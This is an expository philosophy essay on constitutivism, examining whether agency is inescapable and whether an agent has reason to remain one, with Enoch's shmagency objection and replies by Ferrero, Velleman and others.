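# The Inescapability of Agency and Whether an Agent Has Reason to Remain One

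## Why constitutivists say that agency is inescapable

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy about why practical standards, such as "take the means to your ends" or "keep your promises", have authority over what a person does. Constitutivists look for the explanation in the nature of agency, the capacity to act intentionally, guided by what one takes to be reasons. They hold that some standards are part of what it is to act, so these standards apply to anyone who acts at all. Many add that nobody can avoid them by declining to be an agent, because agency is inescapable. Christine Korsgaard, J. David Velleman and Michael Smith have developed the best-known versions of the view, and David Enoch is its best-known critic.

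Constitutivists say that agency is inescapable, yet people fall asleep, go under anaesthetic, slip into comas and die, and they sometimes choose some of these things. If everybody stops being an agent sooner or later, it is not obvious what constitutivists mean by "inescapable", or whether inescapability would give an agent any reason to remain one. The reason they wanted agency to be inescapable helps explain what they mean.

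### Chess and the problem of categorical authority

In chess, bishops move diagonally. Sliding one straight up the board doesn't count as a chess move, even a bad one. Chess also has an aim, checkmate, which makes some legal moves better than others. Philosophers call such rules and aims constitutive because without them the activity would not be chess.

The rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) imagines a chess game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may well be the correct move, but the player should get up and leave. The rules have conditional authority, meaning that they count only for someone who has an independent reason to play.

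The norms of reason and morality seem to work differently from the rules of chess. Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that an "ought" in chess is short for "ought according to the rules of chess", while a moral "ought" has no such qualification. Someone who finds morality tedious is still bound by his promises. Such norms are categorical, which means they bind an agent whatever the agent wants.

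It is hard to explain how anything could have authority of that kind. When someone asks why they should obey a norm, it is natural to cite a further norm that supports it, but then the same question comes up about the further norm. Silverstein thinks the main appeal of constitutivism is that it would end this regress. If a norm is part of what acting is, then asking whether one should act in accordance with it looks confused, rather like asking whether one should play chess by the rules of chess. A second attraction is that constitutivism would end the regress without positing normative facts that are simply there in the universe, so it would not have to explain what such facts are or how anyone finds out about them. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Clark describes this approach, which goes back to Kant, as building the demands of practical reason into the practical point of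 view instead of into the world. Enoch himself, in a later chapter, *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*, calls the constitutivist thought natural and attractive for much this reason.

### The constitutivist argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agency has constitutive standards: aims or principles without which nothing would count as action or agency.
2. Someone who fails altogether to be guided by these standards is not an agent.
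3. We cannot but be agents.
4. So the standards bind us unconditionally, and we need no prior reason to take part in agency before they do.

Step 2 includes the word "altogether" because if every lapse ended one's agency, there could be no bad actions, only perfect ones and mere movements. Constitutivists want a foolish or wicked act to count as a defective action, just as a poor chess player still counts as playing chess. This requires that the agent still be subject to the standard she falls short of.

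Constitutivists disagree about what the standards are. For Velleman, the constitutive aim is self-understanding. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, explains this aim as a drive that operates in every action and steers the agent toward things she can make sense of herself doing. In his replies to critics in the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, Velleman says that an agent also needs some motive besides this drive for what he does.

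Korsgaard (2009) holds in *Self-constitution* that to act is to constitute oneself, which means unifying oneself into the single author of one's movements. On her account, an agent does this by following Kant's hypothetical imperative, to take the means to one's ends, and his categorical imperative, to act only on principles that could hold for everyone.

Smith treats realizing desires as the function of agency, and he thinks that an agent who performed this function as well as possible would also have certain desires that favour moral conduct. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) says that the theory, if it succeeds, would provide an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

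Some critics think that the nature of agency is far too thin to yield anything as rich as morality. That dispute is about the content of agency's standards. Even if the critics are wrong, constitutivists must still explain why those standards have authority over us, and the explanation depends on step 3. The first two steps are still true if we replace "agency" with "chess", since chess has constitutive standards and someone who ignores them altogether is not a chess player. But no categorical requirement follows, because people can do without chess. Constitutivists therefore need the claim that we cannot avoid being agents to show that the standards of agency are more than the rules of another game.

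### Enoch's shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacks the argument at this point and concedes nearly everything else. He supposes that one of the three accounts is right about what agency is, and that definite standards follow from it. He then imagines a being who is unmoved. It replies to Korsgaard that its movements may not count as actions unless it aims at constituting itself, but asks, "But why should I be an agent?" It is content to be a shmagent, a being that closely resembles an agent but lacks the constitutive aim of agency. Strictly speaking, it "shmacts" rather than acts, though the two look much the same from the outside.

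The speech is written for Korsgaard's theory, but Ferrero notes that one can rewrite it for any other constitutivist theory. If the constitutive aim is self-understanding or realizing one's desires, rather than self-constitution, the shmagent will be indifferent to that instead. So constitutivists cannot meet the objection by choosing a better constitutive aim.

The shmagent's question gets its force from the comparison with games. Ferrero illustrates this with a "chess-shmayer", who moves the pieces in ways that look like chess but does not care about checkmate. If told that his last move was illegal, he will agree and carry on. Persuading him to play chess would require giving him a reason to play, and that reason cannot be a rule of chess, because the rules do not yet bind him. A real player who begins to doubt whether she should be playing is in a similar position. She may keep moving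 her pieces while she thinks it over, but her thinking is not a move in the game, and consulting the rules will not answer her question.

If agency is like this, the constitutivist has proved less than step 4 claims. As Silverstein puts Enoch's point, the nature of agency shows only that *if* a person has a reason to be an agent, *then* she has a reason to do whatever the standards of agency require. The constitutivist still has to show that she has a reason to be an agent, which is itself a claim about what there is reason to do. If that reason is derived from the standards of agency, the argument is circular, because so far those standards have authority only on the condition that she has a reason to be an agent. If the reason comes from outside agency, the argument is no longer circular, but the constitutivist has failed to ground all reasons in the nature of agency, since the others depend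 on this one. Enoch concludes of the whole programme that "normativity will not come from what is constitutive of action."

A constitutivist might reply that anyone who can compare agency with shmagency and wonder which to choose must do so from some wider standpoint, which Ferrero calls "uberagency". Perhaps the binding standards are the ones constitutive of uberagency. But if imagining a being indifferent to agency were enough to make agency optional, imagining a being indifferent to uberagency would make that optional too, and the same would hold for any wider standpoint. Enoch's assumptions would therefore make every such standpoint optional, so the constitutivist has to find something wrong with those assumptions.

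The shmagent objects only to the claim that constitutive standards could supply a reason to be an agent. It can accept that there is such a reason, and it need not be a sceptic about morality.

It is also not enough to reply that we, unlike the chess-shmayer, cannot stop being agents. Paakkunainen, who ultimately sides with the constitutivists, illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose I invent a game of stealing food from children, with standards for playing it well, and then find that I cannot quit. Being unable to quit does not seem to give me any reason to take the food. So if inescapability is to help the constitutivist, it has to be something other than being unable to quit.

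Ferrero and Velleman think agency is inescapable because one can ask for reasons only by exercising agency, so the shmagent cannot ask from outside it. Enoch replied in 2011 that even if this were true, it would not give the standards of agency any authority. Paakkunainen instead rejects the demand for a reason to be an agent. She argues that something can ground reasons without our needing a further reason to engage in it, just as the redness of some objects can rest on properties of their surfaces that are not themselves red. If she is right, an agent might have good reasons for getting up, going to work and keeping promises, but no reason to be an agent. The standards of agency would then have authority over agents whether or not they had any reason to remain agents.

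### Ways of ceasing to be an agent

Taken literally, step 3 is false. Korsgaard calls acting our "plight" because she thinks choosing not to act is still something one does. Silverstein replies that he can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up or rolling his chair toward the door, but it would be absurd to conclude that he cannot leave. Similarly, a person who decides to take a nap acts intentionally when she draws the curtains and lies down, but once she falls asleep, she does nothing intentional for the next hour.

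Ferrero defends inescapability but accepts exits of this kind. Those he lists may be involuntary, as when a commuter nods off on the train, or deliberate, as when someone goes to bed or accepts a general anaesthetic. They may also be temporary or permanent, most obviously in the case of death, whether by illness, accident or suicide.

Agency can end for good while the body lives on, as in a permanent coma. Ferrero adds two other examples. Harry Frankfurt's "wanton" is moved by its desires without caring which ones move it. Galen Strawson's "weather-watcher" has thoughts and feelings but cannot do anything about them. Either could be awake and, for all anyone could tell, content. Someone might even find such a life attractive and try to bring it about. So whether to remain an agent is a different question from whether to remain alive, even though the two usually arise together for human beings.

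Sleep belongs on the list because a sleeper cannot weigh reasons or act on them until she wakes, and this is the feature that matters to the debate. Silverstein accordingly treats the choice between a local and a general anaesthetic as a genuine, everyday case of asking whether to suspend one's agency. A sleeper does arguably keep her capacity to act, as a pianist keeps her ability to play while away from the piano. That makes sleep look more like a pause in agency than an exit from it, so a conclusion about naps does not automatically apply to a permanent loss of agency.

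The patient facing that choice raises two questions that are easily confused when agency is called "inescapable". The first is whether the standards of agency bind her now, while she is an agent making up her mind. The second is whether those standards require her to remain an agent by choosing to stay awake. On Enoch's view, the standards bind her now only if she has some independent reason to be an agent. Silverstein thinks that they bind her simply because she is one, and that they may still favour the general anaesthetic, since a norm keeps its authority even when following it means that it will stop applying to us for a while.

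Even if a constitutivist shows that the constitutive standard of agency has authority over someone who is now an agent, she has not yet shown that anyone should remain one. To show that, she would have to argue from the content of the standard. For example, if agency aims at self-understanding, she would need to argue that a person always achieves that aim better awake than asleep. The fact that the patient cannot deliberate without being an agent does not establish this.

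## Ferrero and Velleman: agency can be ended but not stepped outside

Ferrero and Velleman both accept that people stop being agents, sometimes on purpose. They deny that anyone could stand outside agency and, from there, ask for a reason to enter it. Enoch's shmagent would have to occupy that standpoint. If nobody can, the comparison between agency and chess fails, even though people can leave both.

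### Jurisdiction and closure

Ferrero rests his case on two features of agency that he thinks no game or institution has. The first is that agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity. Someone who plays chess or buys a house is also acting intentionally, so she is exercising agency. She also exercises it when she takes up an activity or drops it, which Ferrero calls "bare intentional agency". Sitting down at a chessboard and walking away from it are not chess moves, but people do both for reasons. Ferrero also considers someone who suspends all her commitments at once, including her job, religion and hobbies, to decide which are worth keeping. She would still be exercising agency, because she would be working out what to do.

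The other feature is closure. An activity is closed under reflection if assessing the activity is always an instance of it. Chess is not closed, because a player can stop playing while she decides whether it is a waste of time. But someone deciding whether agency is a waste of time is still exercising it, because weighing reasons for and against something is what agents do. If one of the standards of agency is to take the means to one's ends, that standard applies to her while she works out whether being an agent serves any of her ends.

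Jurisdiction without closure would not be enough. A monastery's rule might cover everything a monk does from waking to sleeping, yet when he considers leaving the order he can give weight to things the rule ignores. An agent who considers leaving agency has no considerations from outside it to draw on, because she treats whatever she counts for or against leaving as a reason for action.

Closure does not put agency beyond criticism, and Ferrero warns against confusing closure with stability. A person may assess agency by its own standards and find that it falls short, but she cannot assess it without using those standards. Ferrero later called this feature dialectical inescapability, to distinguish it from other ways in which agency might be unavoidable. It differs from being unable to quit, since someone forced to play chess at gunpoint can still ask, without relying on the rules of chess,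 whether she has any reason to play.

### What becomes of the shmagent

Ferrero replies to Enoch by asking what the speaker must be like for "Why should I be an agent?" to be a real question. If the shmagent asks it sincerely and would consider an answer, it is asking for reasons and is ready to weigh them. It is therefore already an agent and cannot be asking for a reason to become one. It might want a reason to remain an agent, as any of us might.

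Suppose instead that the shmagent really is indifferent to reasons. Ferrero accepts that such beings are possible, but they do not raise objections. If one produced the sounds of Enoch's speech, it would be like a parrot trained to recite them, and constitutivists would have no objection to answer.

Enoch made the shmagent more persuasive by saying that its "shmactions" are very similar to actions. Ferrero doubts that Enoch is entitled to claim this, because a creature with no concern for reasons would have to keep making, by accident, movements that look like shopping and apologising. He compares this with an old joke that explains the telegraph as a very long dog with its head in Boston and its tail in Springfield, and radio as the same thing without the dog.

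This also deals with the regress of wider standpoints, which relied on imagining a being indifferent to each one. Parrots are indifferent to agency, but nobody thinks we therefore need a reason to be agents. Agency would be optional in the relevant sense only if someone could question it from outside, and according to Ferrero nobody can.

Enoch's fallback was that even if the shmagent cannot quit agency, perhaps it can play along "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero replies with an example of someone playing chess half-heartedly. A bored uncle may move his pieces correctly to amuse a child, but he will make an illegal move if that amuses her more. Although he is not really playing chess, he is really pursuing the aim of amusing her, so he is fully an agent. Likewise, anyone who pretended to be an agent would have to be one to keep up the pretence. Ferrero grants that agency can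 be hard work and that people sometimes wish less of it were expected of them, but he does not think this makes it optional. His reply is convincing about pretence, but less obviously so about someone who finds herself moved by an aim she would rather not have, a case Enoch went on to press.

Ferrero distinguishes two versions of the question "why be an agent?" The external version is asked from a standpoint outside agency, and he holds that nobody can ask it. The internal version is asked by an agent about her own agency. Ferrero thinks this version is intelligible and that nothing in his argument settles the answer. He also accepts that his argument only removes the external standpoint from which the shmagent was supposed to object, and does not refute the shmagent.

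### Leaving on purpose

Closure allows that people can leave agency, as they do when they nap. Ferrero's claim is that a person deciding to leave is looking for a good enough reason, as the standards of agency require of anyone making a decision. If she overlooks something important or misjudges her prospects, her decision is defective in the ordinary way. Deciding to leave does not show that she is indifferent to agency as such, because she is asking whether she should go on with it in her particular circumstances.

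An agent who decides to end her agency must remain an agent long enough to carry out the decision. She must keep to her intention, take the steps it requires, and stop if she learns something that changes the case for it. Ferrero describes a deliberate loss of agency as the culmination of an exercise of agency. Similarly, a government minister resigns by following the procedure for his office, and his resignation does not suggest that its rules never applied to him. But the minister can think the matter over as a private citizen, whereas an agent cannot deliberate from outside her agency.

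Ferrero applies this account to permanent exits as well as temporary ones. On his view, a person considering whether to end her life is an agent, not a shmagent. She is asking the internal question in its most serious form, and the standards of agency bind her for as long as she is asking it.

The account also covers giving up agency permanently without dying. To choose the life of Strawson's weather-watcher, someone would have to compare it with her own and act on the comparison. If the change happened, the resulting creature would be a real shmagent, with no concern for the standards that had governed the choice. Ferrero does not think this is a problem for constitutivism, because the creature would have no complaint. It also could not decide to change back.

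### A patient chooses a general anaesthetic

An example shows which standards apply at which time. Suppose a woman needs hand surgery, and her surgeon offers a local or a general anaesthetic. The general anaesthetic would take up her afternoon and carry slightly more risk, but she is frightened of lying there awake.

While the patient decides, the standards of agency apply to her in full. If Korsgaard is right about them, she must will the means to her end and choose on a principle that could hold for everyone. If Velleman is right, her choice must make sense to her, and given her fear it may well. If she chooses the general anaesthetic, she has to fast and arrange a lift home. If she then absent-mindedly eats breakfast, she fails as an agent while carrying out a plan to stop being one for two hours. She has also promised to phone her brother at noon, when she will be unconscious, so she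 ought to ring him earlier or warn him.

The anaesthetist asks the patient to count backwards from ten, and counting is the last thing she does. Losing consciousness happens to her as a result of what she and the anaesthetist have done, and is not itself something she does. Until it happens she could still raise a hand to stop the procedure, so she is sustaining her decision to go through with it the whole time.

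During the operation she is not doing anything, so the standards have nothing of hers to apply to. She does not call her brother at noon. If she forgot to warn him, she made that mistake in the morning. At noon she is neither a careless agent nor a weak-willed one, because she is not exercising agency at all. The surgeon still has to respect what she agreed to, but that is a requirement on the surgeon.

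When she wakes, the standards apply to her again at once, without her deciding to resume agency or anyone persuading her to. Ferrero makes the general point that an agent is the product of a transition into agency and cannot initiate it. He infers that agency differs from chess in this respect. Someone can ask whether to play chess before she starts or halfway through, and it is the same basic question. With agency, it makes sense to ask whether to leave at some later time, but it may make no sense to ask for a reason to join, since nobody is there yet to act on it. Ferrero finds a similar thought in David Wiggins, who suggested that we need reasons to opt out of our continuing mental lives but do not have to look for reasons to opt in.

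The inescapability of agency explained only why the patient had to weigh her reasons for or against the general anaesthetic by the standards of agency, and was not itself one of those reasons.

### Rational irrationality

The patient's choice might seem unproblematic because she expects to wake up. Ferrero discusses a related kind of case, which he calls "rational irrationality", citing Derek Parfit. An agent sometimes has good reason to make herself irrational for a while. In the example Ferrero takes from Parfit, she does this to defeat a coercive threat. A threat works by giving its victim a reason to comply. If the victim makes herself unresponsive to reasons for an hour, the threat will not get her to comply, and anyone who can see her condition has little to gain by making it.

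During that hour she may do things that are very foolish taken by themselves, but her earlier decision to put herself in that state was sensible. Unlike the anaesthetised patient, she is awake and moving about, so for a time she resembles a lesser kind of agent more than she resembles a sleeper.

Ferrero says that rational irrationality has the same structure as a rational decision to end one's life. In both, the agent does what her practical reasoning supports, and she treats the standards of agency as binding while she carries out her decision. He contrasts both with discovering that there is no reason at all to be an agent, which he thinks would lead her into a paradox.

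A permanent exit from agency resembles rational irrationality in how the agent decides and acts on her decision, but not in what would justify the decision. Ferrero describes rational irrationality as a way of doing better as a rational agent in the long run, and a permanent exit cannot be justified that way. So someone could accept everything he says about threats and anaesthetics and still hold that an agent never has good enough reason to leave agency permanently. That view would need a separate argument, because jurisdiction and closure concern where the question comes up and imply nothing about how to answer it.

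### Velleman on the agency game

Velleman had reached much the same position some years earlier, in answer to a different critic. On his theory, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense, meaning that the person could explain and understand her own behaviour. Her happiness, for example, is a reason to whistle. Her not needing new shoes counts against buying them, because it makes the purchase harder to understand. Nadeem Hussain objected that a person might see that an action would be intelligible and still wonder whether she ought to do it.

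Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, answers that this is not an open question for anyone deciding what to do. A person could cease to care whether her behaviour made sense, but she would then have stopped deciding and would no longer be in control of what she did. He allows that there may be "in some sense" an open question about whether to get into the "agency game" or stay in it. But anyone who asks whether to get in is already in it, and anyone who asks whether to stay must stay in at least long enough to answer no. She can then leave "in a final exercise of agency", and one of his examples is dozing off for a while.

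He adds a remark that bears directly on whether an agent has reason to remain one. Reasons for acting, he writes, are not reasons to start or continue functioning as an agent. They are reasons for someone only "so long and so far as he functions as such". If that is right, the patient's promise gives her a reason to phone her brother, and it gives her no reason to be the kind of being that has reasons. The promise may still be a reason to postpone the operation, since being awake at noon is a means to making the call. What Velleman rules out is a reason to be an agent that comes simply from there being reasons for agents. (He does object to some decisions to die, but his objection appeals to a person's dignity.)

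Velleman also explains why nobody can get a detached view of the constitutive aim. I can dislike the way my nose swells up near a cat, because I do not need my nose to form an opinion about it. Velleman argues that I cannot view my drive to understand myself with the same detachment, because that drive has to be at work for me to reflect on anything. He compares the drive to the point between the eyes from which a person sees, since she is still looking from that point when she looks at it in a mirror.

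Velleman does not think that this settles the question of authority. He says that being unable to withdraw from a drive does not commit a person to approving of it, and he asks what would give the drive rational authority rather than mere motivational force. His answer borrows an idea from Nishiten Shah's work on belief. People already tend to do what makes sense to them. When they consciously adopt this as a norm, they become more consistent and so can understand themselves more easily. The drive toward self-understanding therefore leads people to adopt a norm that endorses it. Velleman was thus already relying on this endorsement as well as on inescapability in 2004, two years before Enoch's paper.

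Velleman replied directly to Enoch in *How We Get Along* (2009), a book based on lectures he gave in London in 2007. Hazlett's (2009) review found that Velleman had already defended most of its positions. Velleman's summary of the book in *Responses to Critics* (2014) begins with someone who sobs uncontrollably, then gets a grip on himself and settles down to have a good cry. His grief is the same throughout, but he now knows what he is crying about and cries partly because it makes sense to. For Velleman, this turns the crying into an action. The standard of making sense is inescapable from the practical perspective, because deciding to act commits a person to it.

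According to Velleman, a rational believer aims to believe a thing only if it is true, not to collect as many truths as possible. She can satisfy that aim by not believing what is false. Likewise, an agent aims to do a thing only if it makes sense, and she can satisfy that aim by not doing what does not make sense. She is not supposed to perform as many intelligible actions as she can, so the patient does not fall short of the aim merely because she could have performed more of them that afternoon by staying awake.

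### Where Ferrero and Velleman differ

Ferrero and Velleman agree that an agent can stop being one and that nobody can question agency from outside it, but Ferrero assumes less. He uses only a general concept of agency that he expects all constitutivists to share, the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. Velleman's argument depends on a particular motive, a drive toward self-understanding. If psychologists showed that people have no such general drive, that would count against Velleman's argument but not Ferrero's. Because Ferrero assumes so little, however, he derives no substantive norms, and he admits that his concept may be too thin to yield any.

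Ferrero and Velleman also read Enoch differently. According to Ferrero, Velleman takes the shmagency objection to suggest that some other activity might be just as inescapable as agency, whereas Ferrero thinks Enoch meant that agency is optional. They still reach similar conclusions about such an activity. A real substitute for agency would need its own counterparts of choice, action and autonomy, and we would have no idea what these were unless they were just the old concepts under new names.

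Velleman still concedes a little to the shmagent. He allows that people may make sense of themselves in different ways, some by telling a story about their lives and others by looking for psychological causes, and that the choice between these may be arbitrary. He calls this a mild version of shmagency. Ferrero agrees that people understand themselves in different ways but denies that this is a concession, since they are all still agents and the variety does not make agency optional.

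Ferrero and Velleman disagree most over whether agency can be shown to justify itself. Both think an agent can use the standards of agency to ask whether she should be an agent without vicious circularity. Ferrero, who credits Velleman with the idea, explains it through chess. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal whether or not anyone has a reason to play, so asking whether to play is different from asking whether the rules themselves are legal. Velleman also argues that the aim of self-understanding ratifies itself. Ferrero makes no such claim for agency in general. He leaves defenders of each constitutivist theory to show that its own standards would justify being an agent, and he expects that some theories might fail this test.

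## Enoch and other critics: being unable to step outside agency proves too little

Ferrero and Velleman argue that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to enter it. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch replies that even if they are right, the standards of agency may have no authority, because they may be as arbitrary as the desires we find ourselves with. A woman who craves salt does not think she is falling short whenever she eats something bland. If being an agent comes with an aim, she finds herself with that aim just as she does with the craving, and it isn't obvious why the aim should count for more.

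### The sceptic who wrote a paper

Enoch accuses Ferrero of "the mistake of the adversarial stance". Ferrero treats the shmagent as an opponent in a debate who loses as soon as he asks for reasons, because asking makes him an agent. Enoch says the sceptic need not be a real person. He is "the embodiment of a problem we face", and the problem comes from our own commitments.

Enoch imagines a philosopher who argues, in a paper, that writing papers rather than books corrupts the intellect. She may look foolish, but if her argument is good, philosophers who write papers and saw nothing wrong with it still have to deal with it, and pointing out that she made it in a paper won't help them. Similarly, Enoch thinks, showing that the shmagent is engaged in reasoning doesn't help those of us who want to know why reasons have authority over us. We need a theory that satisfies us, whether or not any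 sceptic could consistently ask for one.

Ferrero replied in 2018 that the accusation is somewhat disingenuous, since Enoch's original paper had the shmagent speak, and in Ferrero's experience many readers were persuaded because they took the shmagent to be a real possibility. He agrees that defeating an opponent would be a poor way to vindicate practical reason, but he says he was not trying to vindicate it. He was answering an objection that requires a character, because somebody has to ask the external question from outside agency. Determining whether the question can arise therefore requires considering what that questioner would be like.

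According to Ferrero, the philosopher who attacks papers is in a different position, because people who write papers can find her argument convincing without leaving the practice. A similar argument against agency would be an internal challenge. It might show that the standards of agency contradict one another, or that they conflict with other things we are committed to. Constitutivists would have to answer it, but Ferrero finds no such argument in either of Enoch's papers. Enoch claimed that constitutivists could not give somebody outside agency a reason to enter it, which is no objection if nobody could be outside agency to ask for one.

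Ferrero seems right that the two cases differ. But he concedes that constitutivists may, as Enoch argues, still have to settle whether there is a reason to be an agent before they can claim to have vindicated practical reason. If they do, the replies Ferrero and Velleman gave in 2009 were incomplete.

### The grudging patriot

Another of Enoch's arguments doesn't require anyone to stand outside agency. He grants that we may be naturally unable to stop caring about the aim of agency, but he says that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do this".

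Enoch illustrates the point with a man he calls a latent and grudging patriot. The man thinks patriotism is morally unjustified and will argue against it, yet the national anthem moves him and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed. If a friend says "but you do care!", the friend is right, but the man still doesn't know whether he should care. Enoch thinks that an agent who could not give up the constitutive aim of agency would be in the same position.

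Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, points out that this argument doesn't apply to dialectical inescapability, because Ferrero uses that idea only to explain why an agent can't get out of agency by questioning it, not why any norm has authority. The argument does threaten the view that a motive gains authority from being impossible to get rid of, and Ferrero agrees with Enoch about that. We don't think a compulsive hand-washer has a reason to wash her hands again just because she can't stop, and Ferrero asks whether all our reasons could really come from something to which we are, in effect, unwillingly addicted.

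The patriot also raises a difficulty for Ferrero. The half-hearted chess player in Ferrero's earlier reply was pretending, and so was wholeheartedly doing something else, but the patriot is not pretending. If someone could relate to the whole of her agency as the patriot relates to his patriotism, she might have a standpoint neither quite inside agency nor quite outside it, and could perhaps ask the shmagent's question from there.

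Ferrero holds that people who are reluctant about being agents, or committed to it only provisionally while they think it over, are still agents and still subject to the standards of agency. The objection works only if there is someone in whom the aims of agency operate entirely as compulsions, and he can imagine only two such people. One is a pure spectator, who merely observes her own motives and movements. She has no power to accept or reject them, so she cannot ask whether she has reason to go along with them. The other, whom Ferrero models on accounts of schizophrenia, can step back from her motives and always does, refusing to treat any of them as her own. She can ask the question, but stepping back is something she does, and the standards of agency guide it as they guide any other action, even if this is all that remains of her as an agent.

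If Ferrero has covered the possibilities, there is no halfway standpoint. He adds that this does not give anyone a reason to be an agent.

### Which kinds of inescapability survive exit

In his 2018 reply, Ferrero distinguishes several things constitutivists have meant by "inescapable". He first sets aside the claims that nobody can lose her agency and that agents last forever, since both are false. Smith has called it a "grave mistake" to defend constitutivism by insisting that we are necessarily agents. Ferrero agrees that it would be a mistake if it meant that we cannot cease to be agents, but he denies that constitutivists usually mean this.

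The metaphysical kinds of inescapability concern what it is to be an agent or to exercise agency. Korsgaard calls acting our plight, and Katsafanas, who defends a constitutivism inspired by Nietzsche, wrote in 2013 that "any attempt to avoid acting will itself be an action". Ferrero explains what is true in this. An agent has the power to intervene in events or to hold back, and holding back also uses that power. Suppose a woman lying in bed could get up and read but lets herself drift off. Letting it happen is something she does, though drifting off is not. While she is awake she cannot help using her power one way or the other, yet she does fall asleep. She can ask beforehand whether to do so, even though she has to use her agency to get there. Because exit is possible, this version of inescapability fails as a reply to the question "why be an agent?"

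The fact that leaving agency takes time does not show that an agent has no decision to make about leaving. Unlike a chess player, who can stop playing the moment she decides to, nobody can stop being an agent just by deciding to. At most, an agent can decline to interfere with the last stage of a process already under way. Ferrero calls agency "locally relentless" for this reason, and he accepts that this is a real difference from chess.

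Another version starts from the work that being an agent takes. A person has to hold herself together, and she can't stop while she considers whether this is worth doing, the way she could stop playing a game. Ferrero thinks that this makes the question of whether it is worth doing more pressing. It is also true that nobody can be an agent without the features that make something an agent, but this is trivial, and equally true of chess. Still, someone who permanently loses her agency may lose the only kind of existence she cares about, which is much more than she would lose by giving up chess. That could be a strong reason to remain an agent, but it would come from what she cares about, not from the mere fact that agency has constitutive features.

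Agency is psychologically inescapable if we can't help having the aims that make us agents. Katsafanas argued in 2013 that the question "why be an agent?" is then moot, because people have reasons to choose only where they have options. Velleman made a similar suggestion in *How We Get Along*. If they are right, the internal question disappears along with the external one, and nobody needs to look for a reason to remain an agent.

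Ferrero accepts that there are no practical questions without options, which is why nobody has to decide whether there should be laws of nature. But he denies that our motives are beyond our control as those laws are. Even the most stubborn motive ends when the person who has it ceases to be an agent, whether through a drastic change to her mind or through death. Because that option exists, the question of whether to be an agent is not moot. We tend to forget the option because, when we wonder what to do about a motive, we normally assume that we will still be agents afterwards. Someone asking whether to be an agent cannot assume this, since it is what she is asking about.

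He distinguishes this from his own treatment of the external question. A question is moot when there are no alternatives to choose between, whereas the external question fails because there is no standpoint from which to ask it, no matter how many ways there were to stop being an agent.

In *Constitutivism*, an overview of the field, Katsafanas himself allows that agents can escape the constitutive aim by going to sleep, but says that its reasons are inescapable for anyone who is performing intentional actions. He thinks this is wide enough, because ethics is supposed to provide norms only for intentional action. The possibility of exit doesn't threaten this more modest claim. But the claim also implies nothing about whether to go on performing intentional actions, and Katsafanas notes that these reasons might, for all it shows, be weak and always outweighed by others.

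A constitutivist could retreat to the claim that an agent can't shed certain motives without ceasing to be an agent. But an agent may have such a motive and deplore it, as the grudging patriot does. Katsafanas has an ingenious answer. He argues that every deliberate action aims at something the agent approves of, with an approval that would survive her learning more about how the action came about. He also argues that every action aims at meeting and overcoming challenges. This second aim is therefore part of how each of her actions came about, so her approval is stable only if it would survive her learning of that aim. Since she seeks stable approval, she is committed to accepting the second aim.

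Ferrero has reservations about this answer. He also worries more generally that any appeal to approval would make approval, rather than inescapability, the explanation of an aim's authority. We could then ask what reason the agent has to approve, and the constitutivist would face the same difficulties again. In Katsafanas's case the worry seems to apply to the first aim. An agent who wants to approve of her actions may have to accept whatever else plays a part in all of them, but this does not show why her wanting to approve should have authority over her.

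Ferrero keeps only dialectical inescapability, the claim that anyone who asks whether to remain an agent is bound by the standards of agency while asking. The possibility of exit does not defeat this claim, because an agent who leaves those standards behind can no longer ask the question.

Dialectical inescapability also limits what the internal question can show. Since an agent has no independent standards by which to judge those of agency, Ferrero concludes that her question is legitimate, but that her ability to ask it does not yet challenge the authority of agency's standards. It would if she ran into an inconsistency in trying to answer it, and he thinks the critics now have to find one.

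Ferrero (2019) acknowledges in *The simple constitutivist move* that this result is limited. He calls the appeal to inescapability "at best a defensive move" and tells ambitious constitutivists to look elsewhere for the source of authority. He and Enoch therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. Neither thinks that being unable to step outside agency gives its standards authority, but they disagree about whether this is a problem for constitutivism.

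### Tiffany's charge of equivocation

Dialectical inescapability covers only the agency a person needs to ask for reasons. Evan Tiffany argued in 2012 that this is too little to be useful. Asking for a reason may require only the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a duty to keep promises from that. Korsgaard can derive substantial norms because she starts with a richer conception of agency, on which every agent is committed to the categorical imperative. But it seems that someone could have the minimal kind of agency without the richer kind, and could then ask why they should acquire it.

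Tiffany charges that constitutivists equivocate on "agency". They mean the thin kind when they argue that nobody can avoid it, and the rich kind when they derive norms from it. If they kept to one sense, their standards would either be unavoidable but require very little, or require a great deal but be avoidable.

If he is right, there may be more ways out of agency than sleep, coma and death. A man might stop caring whether his behaviour makes sense to him, but still walk to the bakery because he wants bread and knows where to get it. On Velleman's theory he lacks the aim that makes someone an agent, yet he is awake and could apparently wonder whether to take up that aim again. He would then be asking for a reason to become an agent, in Velleman's sense, while not being one. Velleman has to say that this description makes no sense, and that nobody could go to buy bread on purpose without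 some interest in understanding what he was doing.

Leffler defends constitutivists on similar grounds. He says that they usually offer theories of intentional agency as such, not of some superior variety. If one of those theories is correct, there is no thinner kind of agency, or at least none that affects what reasons people have, and Tiffany begs the question by assuming that there is. Animals may be agents of another kind, but constitutivists can say that animals are too different from us for this to matter.

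This defence is fair, but constitutivists must also show that merely asking for a reason commits a person to the categorical imperative, or to whatever standard they favour. Closure doesn't show this, because Ferrero derived it from a deliberately minimal concept. Katsafanas, himself a constitutivist, thinks Korsgaard and Velleman fail here. He says both claim to start from an account of action that nearly everyone accepts, but end up relying on a richer and more controversial one.

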